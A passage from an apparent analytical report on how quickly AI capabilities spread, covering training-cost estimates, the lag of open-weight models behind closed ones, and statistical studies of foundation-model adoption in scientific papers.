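Cottier also estimated what the two models cost to train.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 chips, and Meta used the newer A100, which rented for a similar price but could be up to six times as efficient. A sixfold gain alone would have cut the cost from $12 million to $2 million, leaving only $0.3 million of the fall due to other factors. A threefold gain would have cut it to $4 million, and the rest of the fall would have come from cheaper access to chips or more efficient training. The total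 saving is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from twofold to 22-fold at the extremes of Cottier's ranges.

Better scaling rules offered a further saving. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, so

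C = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Under the new rules, a model with about 15 billion parameters could do as well after reading 1.17 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of the computing, and at OPT-175B's cost per operation, the final run would have cost about $0.6 million. The rules came out too late for OPT-175B, but they also helped later users. At two bytes per parameter, a 175-billion-parameter model takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and has to be split across several processors, while a 15-billion-parameter model takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on one.

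A forecaster who uses only the cost of the final run will expect wider access too soon. Meta's total computing bill was about three and a half times the cost of its final run. Money and skill could also partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a total computing budget of $2 million. With about $10 million, a team of four with two years of relevant experience between them could pay for their mistakes and still succeed.

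### Cheaper computing also helps the leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that falling computing costs let more groups afford a model with a given ability, but also let the leading developers use the savings to build something better. A smaller developer may therefore match last year's best model and still be behind the leaders.

A simple model gives the size of that gap. Suppose that two developers use equally good methods, that the leader spends r times as much on each model, and that the cost of a given ability halves every T months. The follower then reaches the leader's level after

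lag = T × log₂ r

If one developer spends ten times as much as the other and costs halve every year, the lag is about 3.3 years, as in the earlier example of biology models. Both developers keep improving, but the lag stays the same as long as the ratio between their budgets does.

Recent open models have caught up much faster than this. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI gives it 148 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took only about an eleventh as much computing to train. Between 2020 and 2022, better hardware and scaling rules together made a GPT-3-level model about 21 times cheaper, so the cost halved about every five months. Even at that pace,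 the formula predicts a lag of about 18 months for a developer with an eleventh of the computing.

The estimate for GPT-5's computing is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high to explain the difference. Company-wide budgets are also unequal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. The formula's main error is probably its assumption that followers learn nothing from leaders. Followers can read published methods, hire experienced staff and train on a stronger model's output (distillation).

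### How far behind open models are now

Different methods can give very different lags for the same model. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That November, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and that open models were about a year behind in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Llama's lag at 71 days. On Epoch AI's later index, Llama had no lag because it was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

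These figures measure different things. The 16 months is how long it took an open model to match GPT-4. The 71 days is how long Llama came after the first closed model to reach the same score, which was higher than GPT-4's. The zero allows for measurement error, since the difference between Llama's score of 128 on the index and Claude's 130 is not statistically significant.

Most methods of measuring the lag can be drawn as two lines on a graph of scores over time, one for the best closed model so far and one for the best open model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged this distance over all the scores that both kinds of model had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI summarizes as three, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varies widely, however. DeepSeek-V2, for example,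 matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model at the time was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's actual score had to be strictly higher.

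The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two estimates use different methods and periods, and four months is inside the earlier confidence interval. Whether catching up means a statistical tie or a strictly higher score makes a larger difference to the estimate.

The lag also grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Raschka found that a closed model had first reached its score 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Estimates made on release day therefore measure the lag at its lowest. If each new open model is 60 days behind at release and a new one appears every 90 days, the average lag is 60 + 45 = 105 days.

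These averages include only completed waits, so a forecaster can't rely on them alone to predict how long open models will take to match a newly announced closed model. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points and Kimi had 337. Nobody yet knows how long open models will take to reach 368, so the averages omit that wait. This is right truncation again, and it makes the lag look too short if closed models have recently pulled ahead. A forecaster can reduce the bias by including each unfinished wait and recording its length so far as a minimum.

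The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cybersecurity skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June, with earlier closed models. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On long simulated exercises, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer of these exercises and can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked security skill or because they struggled to sustain long work. If they struggled to sustain long work, open models may also lag further on long research tasks than short tests suggest.

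AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its estimates were falling. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher number does not show that the trend reversed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. It found a lag of about four months on cyber skills, so open models may not be unusually slow to catch up in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month lag on a visual test about assembling furniture.

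| Date of estimate | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | TIME, on Epoch AI's report | General ability | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | 7 months |
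| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability on one day | 3 months |

### Why private benchmarks give a longer lag

In 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose organizers keep the questions secret. These figures come from about 110 comparisons on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Each comparison measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score, such as 60%, to when an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, reached several scores in September 2024 that the open model DeepSeek-R1 matched 130 days later.

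Open models do worse on private benchmarks, most likely because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Some developers may also fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI calls tuning a plausible reason and warns that its four-month estimate of the delay may be too low as a result.

Other causes may exaggerate the difference. To keep their questions secret, some organizers run open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and faulty installations can lower the scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private tests. For example, OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark. The private tests also include more abstract reasoning problems, so they might differ from public tests in more than secrecy.

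For scientific work, the figure from private tests is probably the better guide. A researcher's own problem is more like a private test than a public one, because no developer has had a chance to tune a model to it. A forecaster could assume a delay of four to six months for familiar tasks, such as summarizing papers, and eight to ten months for new problems.

### What Cottier expected in 2022

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed about their language models. This proved right for their best models. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings, but Epoch AI can only guess how much computing went into GPT-5. The companies still released weaker open models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch AI's index.

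Cottier also found that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to 2022 had come from a well-funded technology company or a partnership with one, and was 85% confident that there were no exceptions. Other kinds of organisation have since trained models on this scale. Falcon-40B, which passed the 10²³ threshold in 2023, came from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. At the end of 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and two universities released OLMo 2 13B, which took about 1.5 times as much computing as GPT-3.

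The forecast that about 20 more organizations would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 is harder to check. Epoch AI's data include models above the computing threshold from at least six newcomers by then: Alibaba, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, MosaicML and the Technology Innovation Institute. A full count would also have to include organizations that built such models but kept them closed.

Cottier's strongest claim was that computing would remain the main obstacle to matching the best models. Llama 3.1 405B did take about 120 times as much computing as GPT-3, and large companies still build the leading open models. But the lag shrank, partly because developers with less computing caught up faster than their budgets would suggest, and partly because more of the companies that could afford such models published the weights. The developers of the nine incremental models before OPT-175B could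 have ended the wait sooner by publishing theirs.

A business-as-usual forecast therefore depends on a few companies' release habits. According to Raschka, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Chinese and was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and no other country had released a comparable model, the lag that day could have been almost twice as long.

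### From a download to daily use

A scientist who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and, even at one byte per parameter, would need 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far more than most laboratories own. Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. For a scientist with one such card, the lag can therefore be up to a year instead of three or four months.

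Skill was a larger obstacle than hardware in Cottier's 2022 comparison of two ways to generate 150 million English words.

| | Running BLOOM independently | Using GPT-3 through OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $240 | $4,000 |
| Skill needed | An excellent computer science graduate with relevant training, working for three months | Almost none |

Running BLOOM independently saves $3,760 but takes three months of skilled work. If that work costs $15,000, a laboratory must generate about 600 million words to break even. A biologist who needs five million would pay about $133 for the hosted service. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run a GPT-3-like model themselves, a tiny share of the world's scientists.

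Outside companies now run open models for customers, which removes most of the installation work. But easier access gives a scientist little reason to switch from a closed model. AISI compared the closed Claude Opus 4.6 with the open GLM-5.2 on security tasks that both solved every time, and put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude and $6.12 for GLM. A researcher with 20 such tasks a month would save about $180, but a few hours spent correcting a weaker model's mistakes might cancel out that saving. The saving matters much more to someone who wants to process a million documents.

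Some scientists have stronger reasons to choose an open model. A hospital researcher can keep patient records on the hospital's own computers. A psychologist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, which is difficult with a hosted model because its owner can change or withdraw it. Researchers who need to retrain a model or examine its inner workings may have to use an open one.

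For everyone else, an open release may change little if a good hosted model is already available. The date a model became downloadable gives a forecaster only the earliest date scientists could have started using it, and the models in their papers can be much older than the newest ones available.

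## Half a million papers: which models scientists adopt and when

Foundation models are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include language models such as GPT-3, protein models such as AlphaFold 2 and image classifiers such as ResNet (2015). In 2024, about 1.5% of scientific papers used one of these models to produce a result. The models were three to six years old on average, depending on the field. Both figures come from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), MIT FutureTech's study of half a million papers. The research group revised several of its estimates in October 2026.

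### Separating use from mention

The researchers listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and collected 522,248 papers that cite them. To distinguish using a model from only mentioning it, they extracted 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context, and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sort the citations into three classes.

| Class | What the citing scientists did |
|---|---|
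| Background | Mentioned the model, its method or its data |
| Use | Ran the model without changing its weights |
| Customization | Trained the model further, usually on their own data |

Adoption means use or customization. One sentence of either kind is enough to make a paper an adopter, so papers that cite a model many times run a higher risk of misclassification. GPT-4.1-mini mistakes about 4.6% of background sentences for adoption. If its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly counts a paper with n background sentences is

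1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

This comes to about 5% for a paper with one such sentence and 38% for a paper with ten.

To correct the count, the researchers hand-checked papers in which the classifier had flagged exactly one sentence. Suppose that 10% of the papers with three citing sentences have one flag, and that 40% of those flags are wrong. Then 4% of the papers are false adopters with one wrong flag. The error rate implies that these make up about 95% of all false adopters, and the rest have two or three wrong flags. The researchers would therefore subtract 4% / 0.95 = 4.2% of the papers. Without such corrections, they would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%.

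Plain citation counts do much worse. Over the last five years of data, they overstate adoption by 160% (141% in the first version of the study), so for every 100 papers that adopted a foundation model, 260 cited one. This is because most citing papers only mention the model. In 2024, 2.5% of all papers cited foundation models purely as background, while 1.5% adopted one.

The study could also miss real adopters. Trišović and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because the classifier misses a paper only if it overlooks every sentence that reports using the model. But in a later solo study of language models, *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), the same classifier recognized only 57.6% of adoption sentences in a hand-labelled sample. At that rate, it would miss 42% of papers that report their use in one sentence and 8% of those that report it in three. Both studies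 also miss scientists who use a model without citing it, and they exclude the use of models for help with writing.

Paywalls are another source of error, since the researchers could read only open-access papers. If 1,000 papers cited a model in some year and the researchers could read 400 of them, they counted each of the 400 as 2.5 papers. This gives the right total only if scientists who publish behind paywalls adopt models at the same rate as those who publish open-access papers.

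Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used abstracts to separate adoption from mention. They had a language model extract the sentences on methods from about 227 million works and label each method as AI or not. Among works from 2024 that described a method, 10.7% used AI in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. These shares are higher than FutureTech's partly because they cover every AI method, including small neural networks that a team trains for a single project, and because they leave out works with no stated method.

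Counting only abstracts misses much of the use of AI and makes its growth look faster. In about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS One*, Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but in only 2.1% of the abstracts. The share rose about fourfold in abstracts, from 1.1% of articles published through 2019 to 4.6% of those published in 2020–2024, but only about twofold in full texts, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Some of the growth in abstracts therefore came from authors becoming more likely to mention AI there.

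### Adoption by field

In the revised FutureTech data, the share of papers adopting foundation models rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, a 25-fold increase, or about 50% a year. In the first version, the share was 0.03% in 2015 and 1.4% in 2024. In 2023, about 60,500 papers used a foundation model unchanged and 20,700 customized one.

The table covers the 12 fields with enough readable papers for detailed estimates. The last three columns describe papers from 2019 to 2024.

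| Field | Adoption in 2024 | Yearly growth in use, three years to 2023 | Average model age, years | Open-weight share | Most-adopted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 38% | 26% | 3.3 | 86% | BERT-Large |
| Computer science | 19% | 19% | 4.7 | 77% | ResNet-152 |
| Engineering | 4.3% | 10% | 5.5 | 76% | ResNet-152 |
| Mathematics | 2.1% | 20% | 5.2 | 68% | ResNet-152 |
| Environmental science | 1.9% | 14% | 5.4 | 81% | ResNet-152 |
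| Biology | 1.7% | 107% | 4.0 | 85% | AlphaFold 2 |
| Psychology | 1.1% | 50% | 4.5 | 79% | BERT-Large |
| Medicine | 1.0% | 25% | 5.4 | 78% | ResNet-152 |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | 162% | 3.3 | 89% | AlphaFold 2 |
| Economics | 0.9% | 25% | 4.6 | 74% | BERT-Large |
| Materials science | 0.6% | 29% | 5.8 | 79% | ResNet-152 |
| Physics | 0.5% | 21% | 6.0 | 67% | ResNet-152 |

Linguists adopted foundation models at 76 times the rate of physicists. Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, work directly on the text that linguists study. One paper can also count in several fields in the database, so many of the linguistics papers may be computer science papers too.

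In nine of the 12 fields, use grew by only 10% to 29% a year in the three years to 2023, well below the long-run average of about 50% for all papers. The exceptions were psychology, biology and chemistry, whose growth rates are not corrected for false adopters. AlphaFold 2 probably drove much of the growth in biology and chemistry. Adoption would reach about 11% of all papers by 2029 if it grew by 50% a year, but only about 4% if it grew by 20%. The 20% projection could prove too low, because the growth rates end too early to capture most papers written with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

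A model used in few of a field's papers can still be used heavily in one specialty. AlphaFold 2 accounts for 48% of adoptions in biology papers since 2023, which suggests that roughly 0.8% of biology papers used it in 2024. That year, it contributed to between 20% and 28% of newly deposited protein structures.

Trišović and colleagues compare foundation models with microscopy, which an estimated 36% of biomedical studies use, and supercomputers, which 8–11% of computational science papers rely on. They take this as a sign that adoption could still grow a great deal. The comparison makes a ceiling well above 1.5% plausible, but we can't infer the ceiling for a particular model from it.

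### Why the models in papers are old

The models used in papers can average three to six years old even if scientists try them sooner. Suppose every laboratory in a field adopts a model on the day of its release and publishes one paper with it at the end of each of the next six years. The model's average age in those papers is 3.5 years, although nobody waited to adopt it. Research and publication add further delay, as they did for protein structures.

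The average mostly reflects how long established models stay in use. ResNet-152 is still the most-adopted model in computer science, engineering and medicine, and BERT-Large has made up 19% of adoptions in linguistics papers since 2023, when it was at least four years old.

In 10 of the 12 fields, the average age is slightly higher in papers since 2023 than over the whole period from 2019. In engineering, for example, it is 6.1 years instead of 5.5. Part of this increase is automatic, because a paper from 2019 could not use a version of ResNet more than four years old, while a paper from 2024 could use one that was nearly nine.

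### The gap in size

The first version of the FutureTech study found that the median model built in 2024 was 26 times larger than the median model scientists adopted that year. The revised version compares means instead, and finds a ratio of 6.9. Both figures describe 2024, so the lower ratio does not mean that scientists closed most of the gap.

The revised mean appears to be a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the sizes. In computer science, the average adopted model has 137 million parameters, but a quarter of adopted models have about 2 billion or more. Those large models alone would raise an ordinary average to about 500 million.

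An invented example with three models on each side shows how far the measures can diverge.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Median | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion | 100 million | 215 million | 3.4 billion |
| Built | 100 million | 3 billion | 10 billion | 3 billion | 1.4 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Gap | 10 times | 30 times | None | 30 times | 6.7 times | 1.3 times |

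The median gap depends only on the middle models. The geometric mean also includes the largest models, which are equal here, so it gives a smaller gap. Other revisions to the data may explain part of the change from 26 to 6.9.

With either measure, the gap has reversed since the mid-2010s. In 2015, the mean adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the mean model built, because scientists favoured image classifiers that were large for their time. Scientists then kept using models of similar size while developers built much larger ones. By 2024, almost three-quarters of adopted models still had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of new models had at least a billion. But the average adopted model grew about fourfold between 2022 and 2024, mostly because scientists took up more language models and models that handle several kinds of data.

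The gap partly reflects the different purposes of scientists and developers. Image models account for 62% of scientists' use but only 18% of the models developers build. About half of the models developers build are language models. An ecologist who counts birds in photographs may gain nothing from a model with 100 billion parameters.

Trişović and colleagues suspect that small models hold some scientists back. In papers since 2020, using a model ten times larger was associated with 1.2 times as many citations and with publication in a journal whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite it) was 0.9 higher. But well-funded laboratories can afford larger models and publish more often in prominent journals, so the correlation is weak evidence that larger models improved the research.

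### Open weights

Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. The first version of the study gave 92%. Both are well above the 48% of all foundation models that are open. Scientists customized open models in 40% of adoptions and closed ones in 18%.

Use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones. Closed-model use therefore grew about 143-fold in three years, which is possible only from a tiny base. By 2024, scientists had adopted models with 100 billion or more parameters, such as GPT-4, fewer than 10,000 times in total. The adoptions recorded in papers are mostly of small, open models, so they give a forecaster little evidence about how a large model available only through hosted access will spread.

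### What predicts adoption

Scientists who know AI researchers are more likely to start using AI. Bianchini, Mueller and Pelletier (2023) used keywords to identify AI research in papers from 2012 to 2020 and examined which scientists outside computer science took up AI. These scientists tended to explore new topics and to collaborate with computer scientists, experienced AI users and early-career researchers. They also tended to work at institutions with high citation impact and a record of publishing on AI. Most of these factors still mattered when scientists used AI again.

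Local computing power made little difference, except in a few disciplines such as chemistry and medicine. This may be because the adopted models were small. A laboratory can run a model like ResNet on one ordinary graphics card. Computing costs could still be a reason why scientists avoid the largest models, an explanation Trišović and colleagues consider plausible. A scientist with too few processors for a large model could still start using AI with a small one.

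Collaborators are important here much as personal contact was in the spread of Feynman diagrams, and in both cases cause and effect are hard to separate. A chemist who has already decided to try AI may look for a computer scientist to work with, so the decision would explain the collaboration seen in the data. Personal contact might also matter less for a chatbot than for the methods of 2012–2020, many of which required programming. But people still need to learn how to use the newer tools. In *Who Uses AI in Research, and for What?*, Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers at two leading German research organizations, where AI use was already widespread, and found that effective use required training and hands-on experience.

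Hosted access may also increase adoption. In Trišović's study of language models, those available through a developer's programming interface were adopted about five times as often as others from the same year, after adjusting for size and type. The estimate is very uncertain because few of the models had such an interface, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

### The argument that institutions keep diffusion slow

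The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions limit the spread of AI more than the technology does. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products, a person or firm deciding to adopt one, and the wider social process of diffusion. In slides on the essay, Narayanan lists a speed limit for each stage. Developers have to make products reliable, users have to learn them, and organizations, laws and norms may have to change. The two expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because a better model can't remove obstacles outside it.

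Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating access as use. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They attribute the first surge to curiosity, which is weak evidence of how soon people will reorganize their work around a tool.

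But the example of the thinking models also suggests that some obstacles to adoption can be removed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Much of the obstacle was apparently a menu that most people ignored, and OpenAI removed it with one product release. Habits and institutions are harder to change, so a forecaster should check which kind of obstacle is slowing adoption before assuming that the obstacle will last for decades.

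In science, a 1.5% share after years of free access to many models fits the slow-diffusion argument, but the differences between fields fit it less well. Linguists and physicists work in similar universities, apply for similar grants and go through peer review, yet their adoption rates differ 76-fold. Whether a model suits a field's data seems to matter at least as much as institutions do.

People who think diffusion is speeding up can point to surveys. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that, in a survey of more than 2,400 researchers, the share who used AI tools rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. The share who used them for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the increase for research and publication tasks corresponds to a growth rate k of 0.69 a year, compared with about 0.40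 for foundation models in papers since 2016.

The survey has a much lower threshold for use than the paper counts, since a researcher who asks a chatbot to polish a cover letter may qualify as a user. Researchers interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents became less optimistic about AI's current abilities as they gained experience with it, so some may not come to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".

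Papers from the next few years should help settle the dispute. If trying a tool soon leads to relying on it, adoption in papers should accelerate as projects begun in 2024 and 2025 are published. If institutions are the main limit, adoption in papers should keep growing at about its earlier rate despite the jump in the surveys.

### The rise and fall of individual language models

Trišović also measured how long scientists keep using individual models, tracking 62 language models from 2019 to 2025 through 108,514 papers that cited them. Of those papers, 22,504 used a model. The number of papers using a given model each year typically rose, peaked and fell. If scientists had kept using each model, the yearly number would have levelled off instead.

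To locate the peak, Trišović scaled each model's yearly count to its own maximum and fitted the curve

u(τ) = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

where τ is the model's age in years. When β₂ is negative, the curve peaks at τ* = −β₁/(2β₂). For models from 2023, the fit gave β₁ = 1.38 and β₂ = −0.45, so

τ* = 1.38 / (2 × 0.45) = 1.5 years

For models from 2019, the peak came at 4.0 years. Across all models, it came at 3.6 years (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 3.9).

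A second calculation used a separate peak age for each of 57 models and related its logarithm to the release year:

ln τ* = α₀ + α₁Y

Each later release year went with a 27% shorter time to peak (estimated α₁ = −0.318, and 1 − e^(−0.318) = 0.27). A model's lifespan, which Trišović defines as the time its use stays above half its peak, shrank by about 23% for each later release year.

Extending the 27% trend from the 2023 figure gives a peak after

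- 1.5 × 0.73 = 1.1 years for a model released in 2024
- 1.5 × 0.73² = 0.8 years for 2025
- 1.5 × 0.73³ = 0.6 years for 2026

The last figure is hard to believe. For it to hold, scientists would have to learn of the model, finish a project with it and publish the results within about seven months of the release, and then start publishing fewer such papers. A few conference papers appear that fast, but most research does not. So the trend would have to flatten even if the estimate up to 2023 were exactly right.

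### Testing the shrinking life cycle

The data end in 2025, so they cover only three years in which a peak could appear for a model from 2023, compared with seven for a model from 2019. This is another case of right truncation, and the timing of the estimated peaks closely follows the length of each model's record.

| Release year | Years of data | Middle of the record, years | Estimated peak, years |
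|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A faulty method that always placed the peak in the middle of the record would show the time to peak falling by 19% a year, even if scientists' behaviour had not changed.

Trišović checked for this problem by dropping the newest models. The trend weakened from 27.2% to 23.5% when the sample included only models with at least three years of possible observation, and to 17.9% with at least four. Trišović argues that a trend produced by truncation would have collapsed towards zero. That would be true if the remaining models all had equally long records, but models from 2019 still have two more years of data than models from 2021, so truncation would produce a weaker trend too.

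| Release years included | Trišović's yearly fall in time to peak | Yearly fall if every peak were mid-record |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 27.2% | 19% |
| 2019–2022 | 23.5% | 17% |
| 2019–2021 | 17.9% | 15% |

The two columns are almost the same for the oldest models, which have the most complete records, so the check doesn't rule out that truncation causes most of the trend.

The other checks address different errors. A more flexible curve gave similar peak ages, but it was fitted to the same records. Counting each model family once, with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a single case, left the trend at 26.9%. Allowing for model size strengthened it to 30%. Trišović also found that release year predicts a model's life cycle far better than its size, design or openness does. Truncation could produce that result too, because release year determines how many years of data a model has.

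The number of recent models that have already peaked is better evidence of a real change. Trišović left models that were still rising out of the estimates, which could have removed most of the slow ones. But of the 21 models from 2023, only one was still rising after three years, and 19 had peaked. Models from 2019 were, on average, still gaining users at that age. Over the first three years, where the records are equally long, the newer models do seem to have declined sooner.

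This comparison is weakened by the study's requirement that each model have at least three years of observed adoption. A 2023 model could meet it only if scientists published papers using the model in the year of its release, whereas a 2019 model could start slowly and still qualify. The recent group may therefore contain mostly models that scientists adopted quickly.

The counts for 2025 may also be too low. Semantic Scholar, the database behind both studies, adds papers with a delay, and FutureTech's copy from March 2025 had fewer papers for 2024 than for 2023. Trišović used a copy from February 2026. Suppose that 20, 60 and 80 papers really used a 2023 model in its first three years. The fitted curve would peak at 3.0 years, beyond the data, and Trišović would class the model as still rising. If a fifth of the papers from 2025 were missing from the database, the counts would be 20, 60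 and 64, and the fitted peak would move to 2.1 years, so a model that was still gaining users would appear to be in decline.

A fairer test would use three years of data for every model and measure each model's share of all papers instead of a raw count, since using shares would largely cancel the effect of the missing papers. Repeating the study in 2027 would also help, because the record of 2025 papers should be nearly complete by then and the 2023 models would have two more years of data.

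Language models probably peak sooner than they did in 2019, but the 27% rate is likely too steep. Applying the 17.9% rate to the 2.0 years for 2022 models gives 1.3 years for 2024 models, 1.1 for 2025 and 0.9 for 2026. Truncation may explain much of even that lower rate, so one to two years is a more sensible range for a language model released in 2026.

The estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of models. ResNet was still the most-adopted model in several fields nine years after its release, and AlphaFold 2 increased its share of adoptions in biology and chemistry after 2023. Scientists have less reason to replace a model when it does a narrow task well and no clearly better one is freely available.

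A language model's short life cycle lowers the share of a field's scientists it can reach, because a successor arrives before slower scientists have tried it. A forecast for a named language model therefore needs a lower ceiling than a forecast for the ability it provides.

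## Chatbots and coding agents in research: spread through hosted services

Citation counts miss most of what scientists do with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A physicist who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph or look for a gap in an argument rarely cites the model. Researchers have therefore searched the wording of papers for traces of chatbots, surveyed scientists, and counted authors' disclosures of AI use. By these measures, hosted chatbots have spread much faster than the models in the citation data. In 2026, disclosed use in mathematics rose from a few percent of papers to about half within eight months.

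### What a finished product leaves to forecast

A hosted chatbot is ready to use on the day it launches. Nobody has to reproduce the model or build a simpler interface first, so the forecast can omit those two stages. The time open models take to catch up with hosted ones matters only to scientists who need their own copy. For other scientists, the remaining obstacles are price, permission and habit.

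Upgrades can spread even faster than new services. When the owner replaces the model behind a chatbot, existing users get the new one without installing anything. If 60% of a field's scientists already use the chatbot every week, the new model reaches that share of the field on its first day. With the average Bass coefficients from consumer products, a new product would need about seven and a half years to get that far, even if everyone eventually adopted it. A forecaster should therefore start the curve for an upgraded model at the service's existing level of use.

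Habit is harder to forecast, because a scientist who uses a chatbot every week may use it only for emails, and a better model doesn't automatically change that. Scientists can also lose permissions if the owner tightens its rules.

### Counting excess words

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used this habit to estimate how many abstracts had passed through a model. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Their data were 15.1 million English-language abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database. The method has five steps:

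1. For each word, find the share of each year's abstracts that contain it.
2. Draw a line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extend it to 2024. This gives the expected frequency, q. The researchers left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it.
3. Subtract q from the observed 2024 frequency, p, to get the gap, p − q.
4. Keep only words of style, because a topic word such as "covid" can rise for other reasons. This left 379 words.
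5. Repeat the calculation for a group of these words, using the share of abstracts that contain at least one of them.

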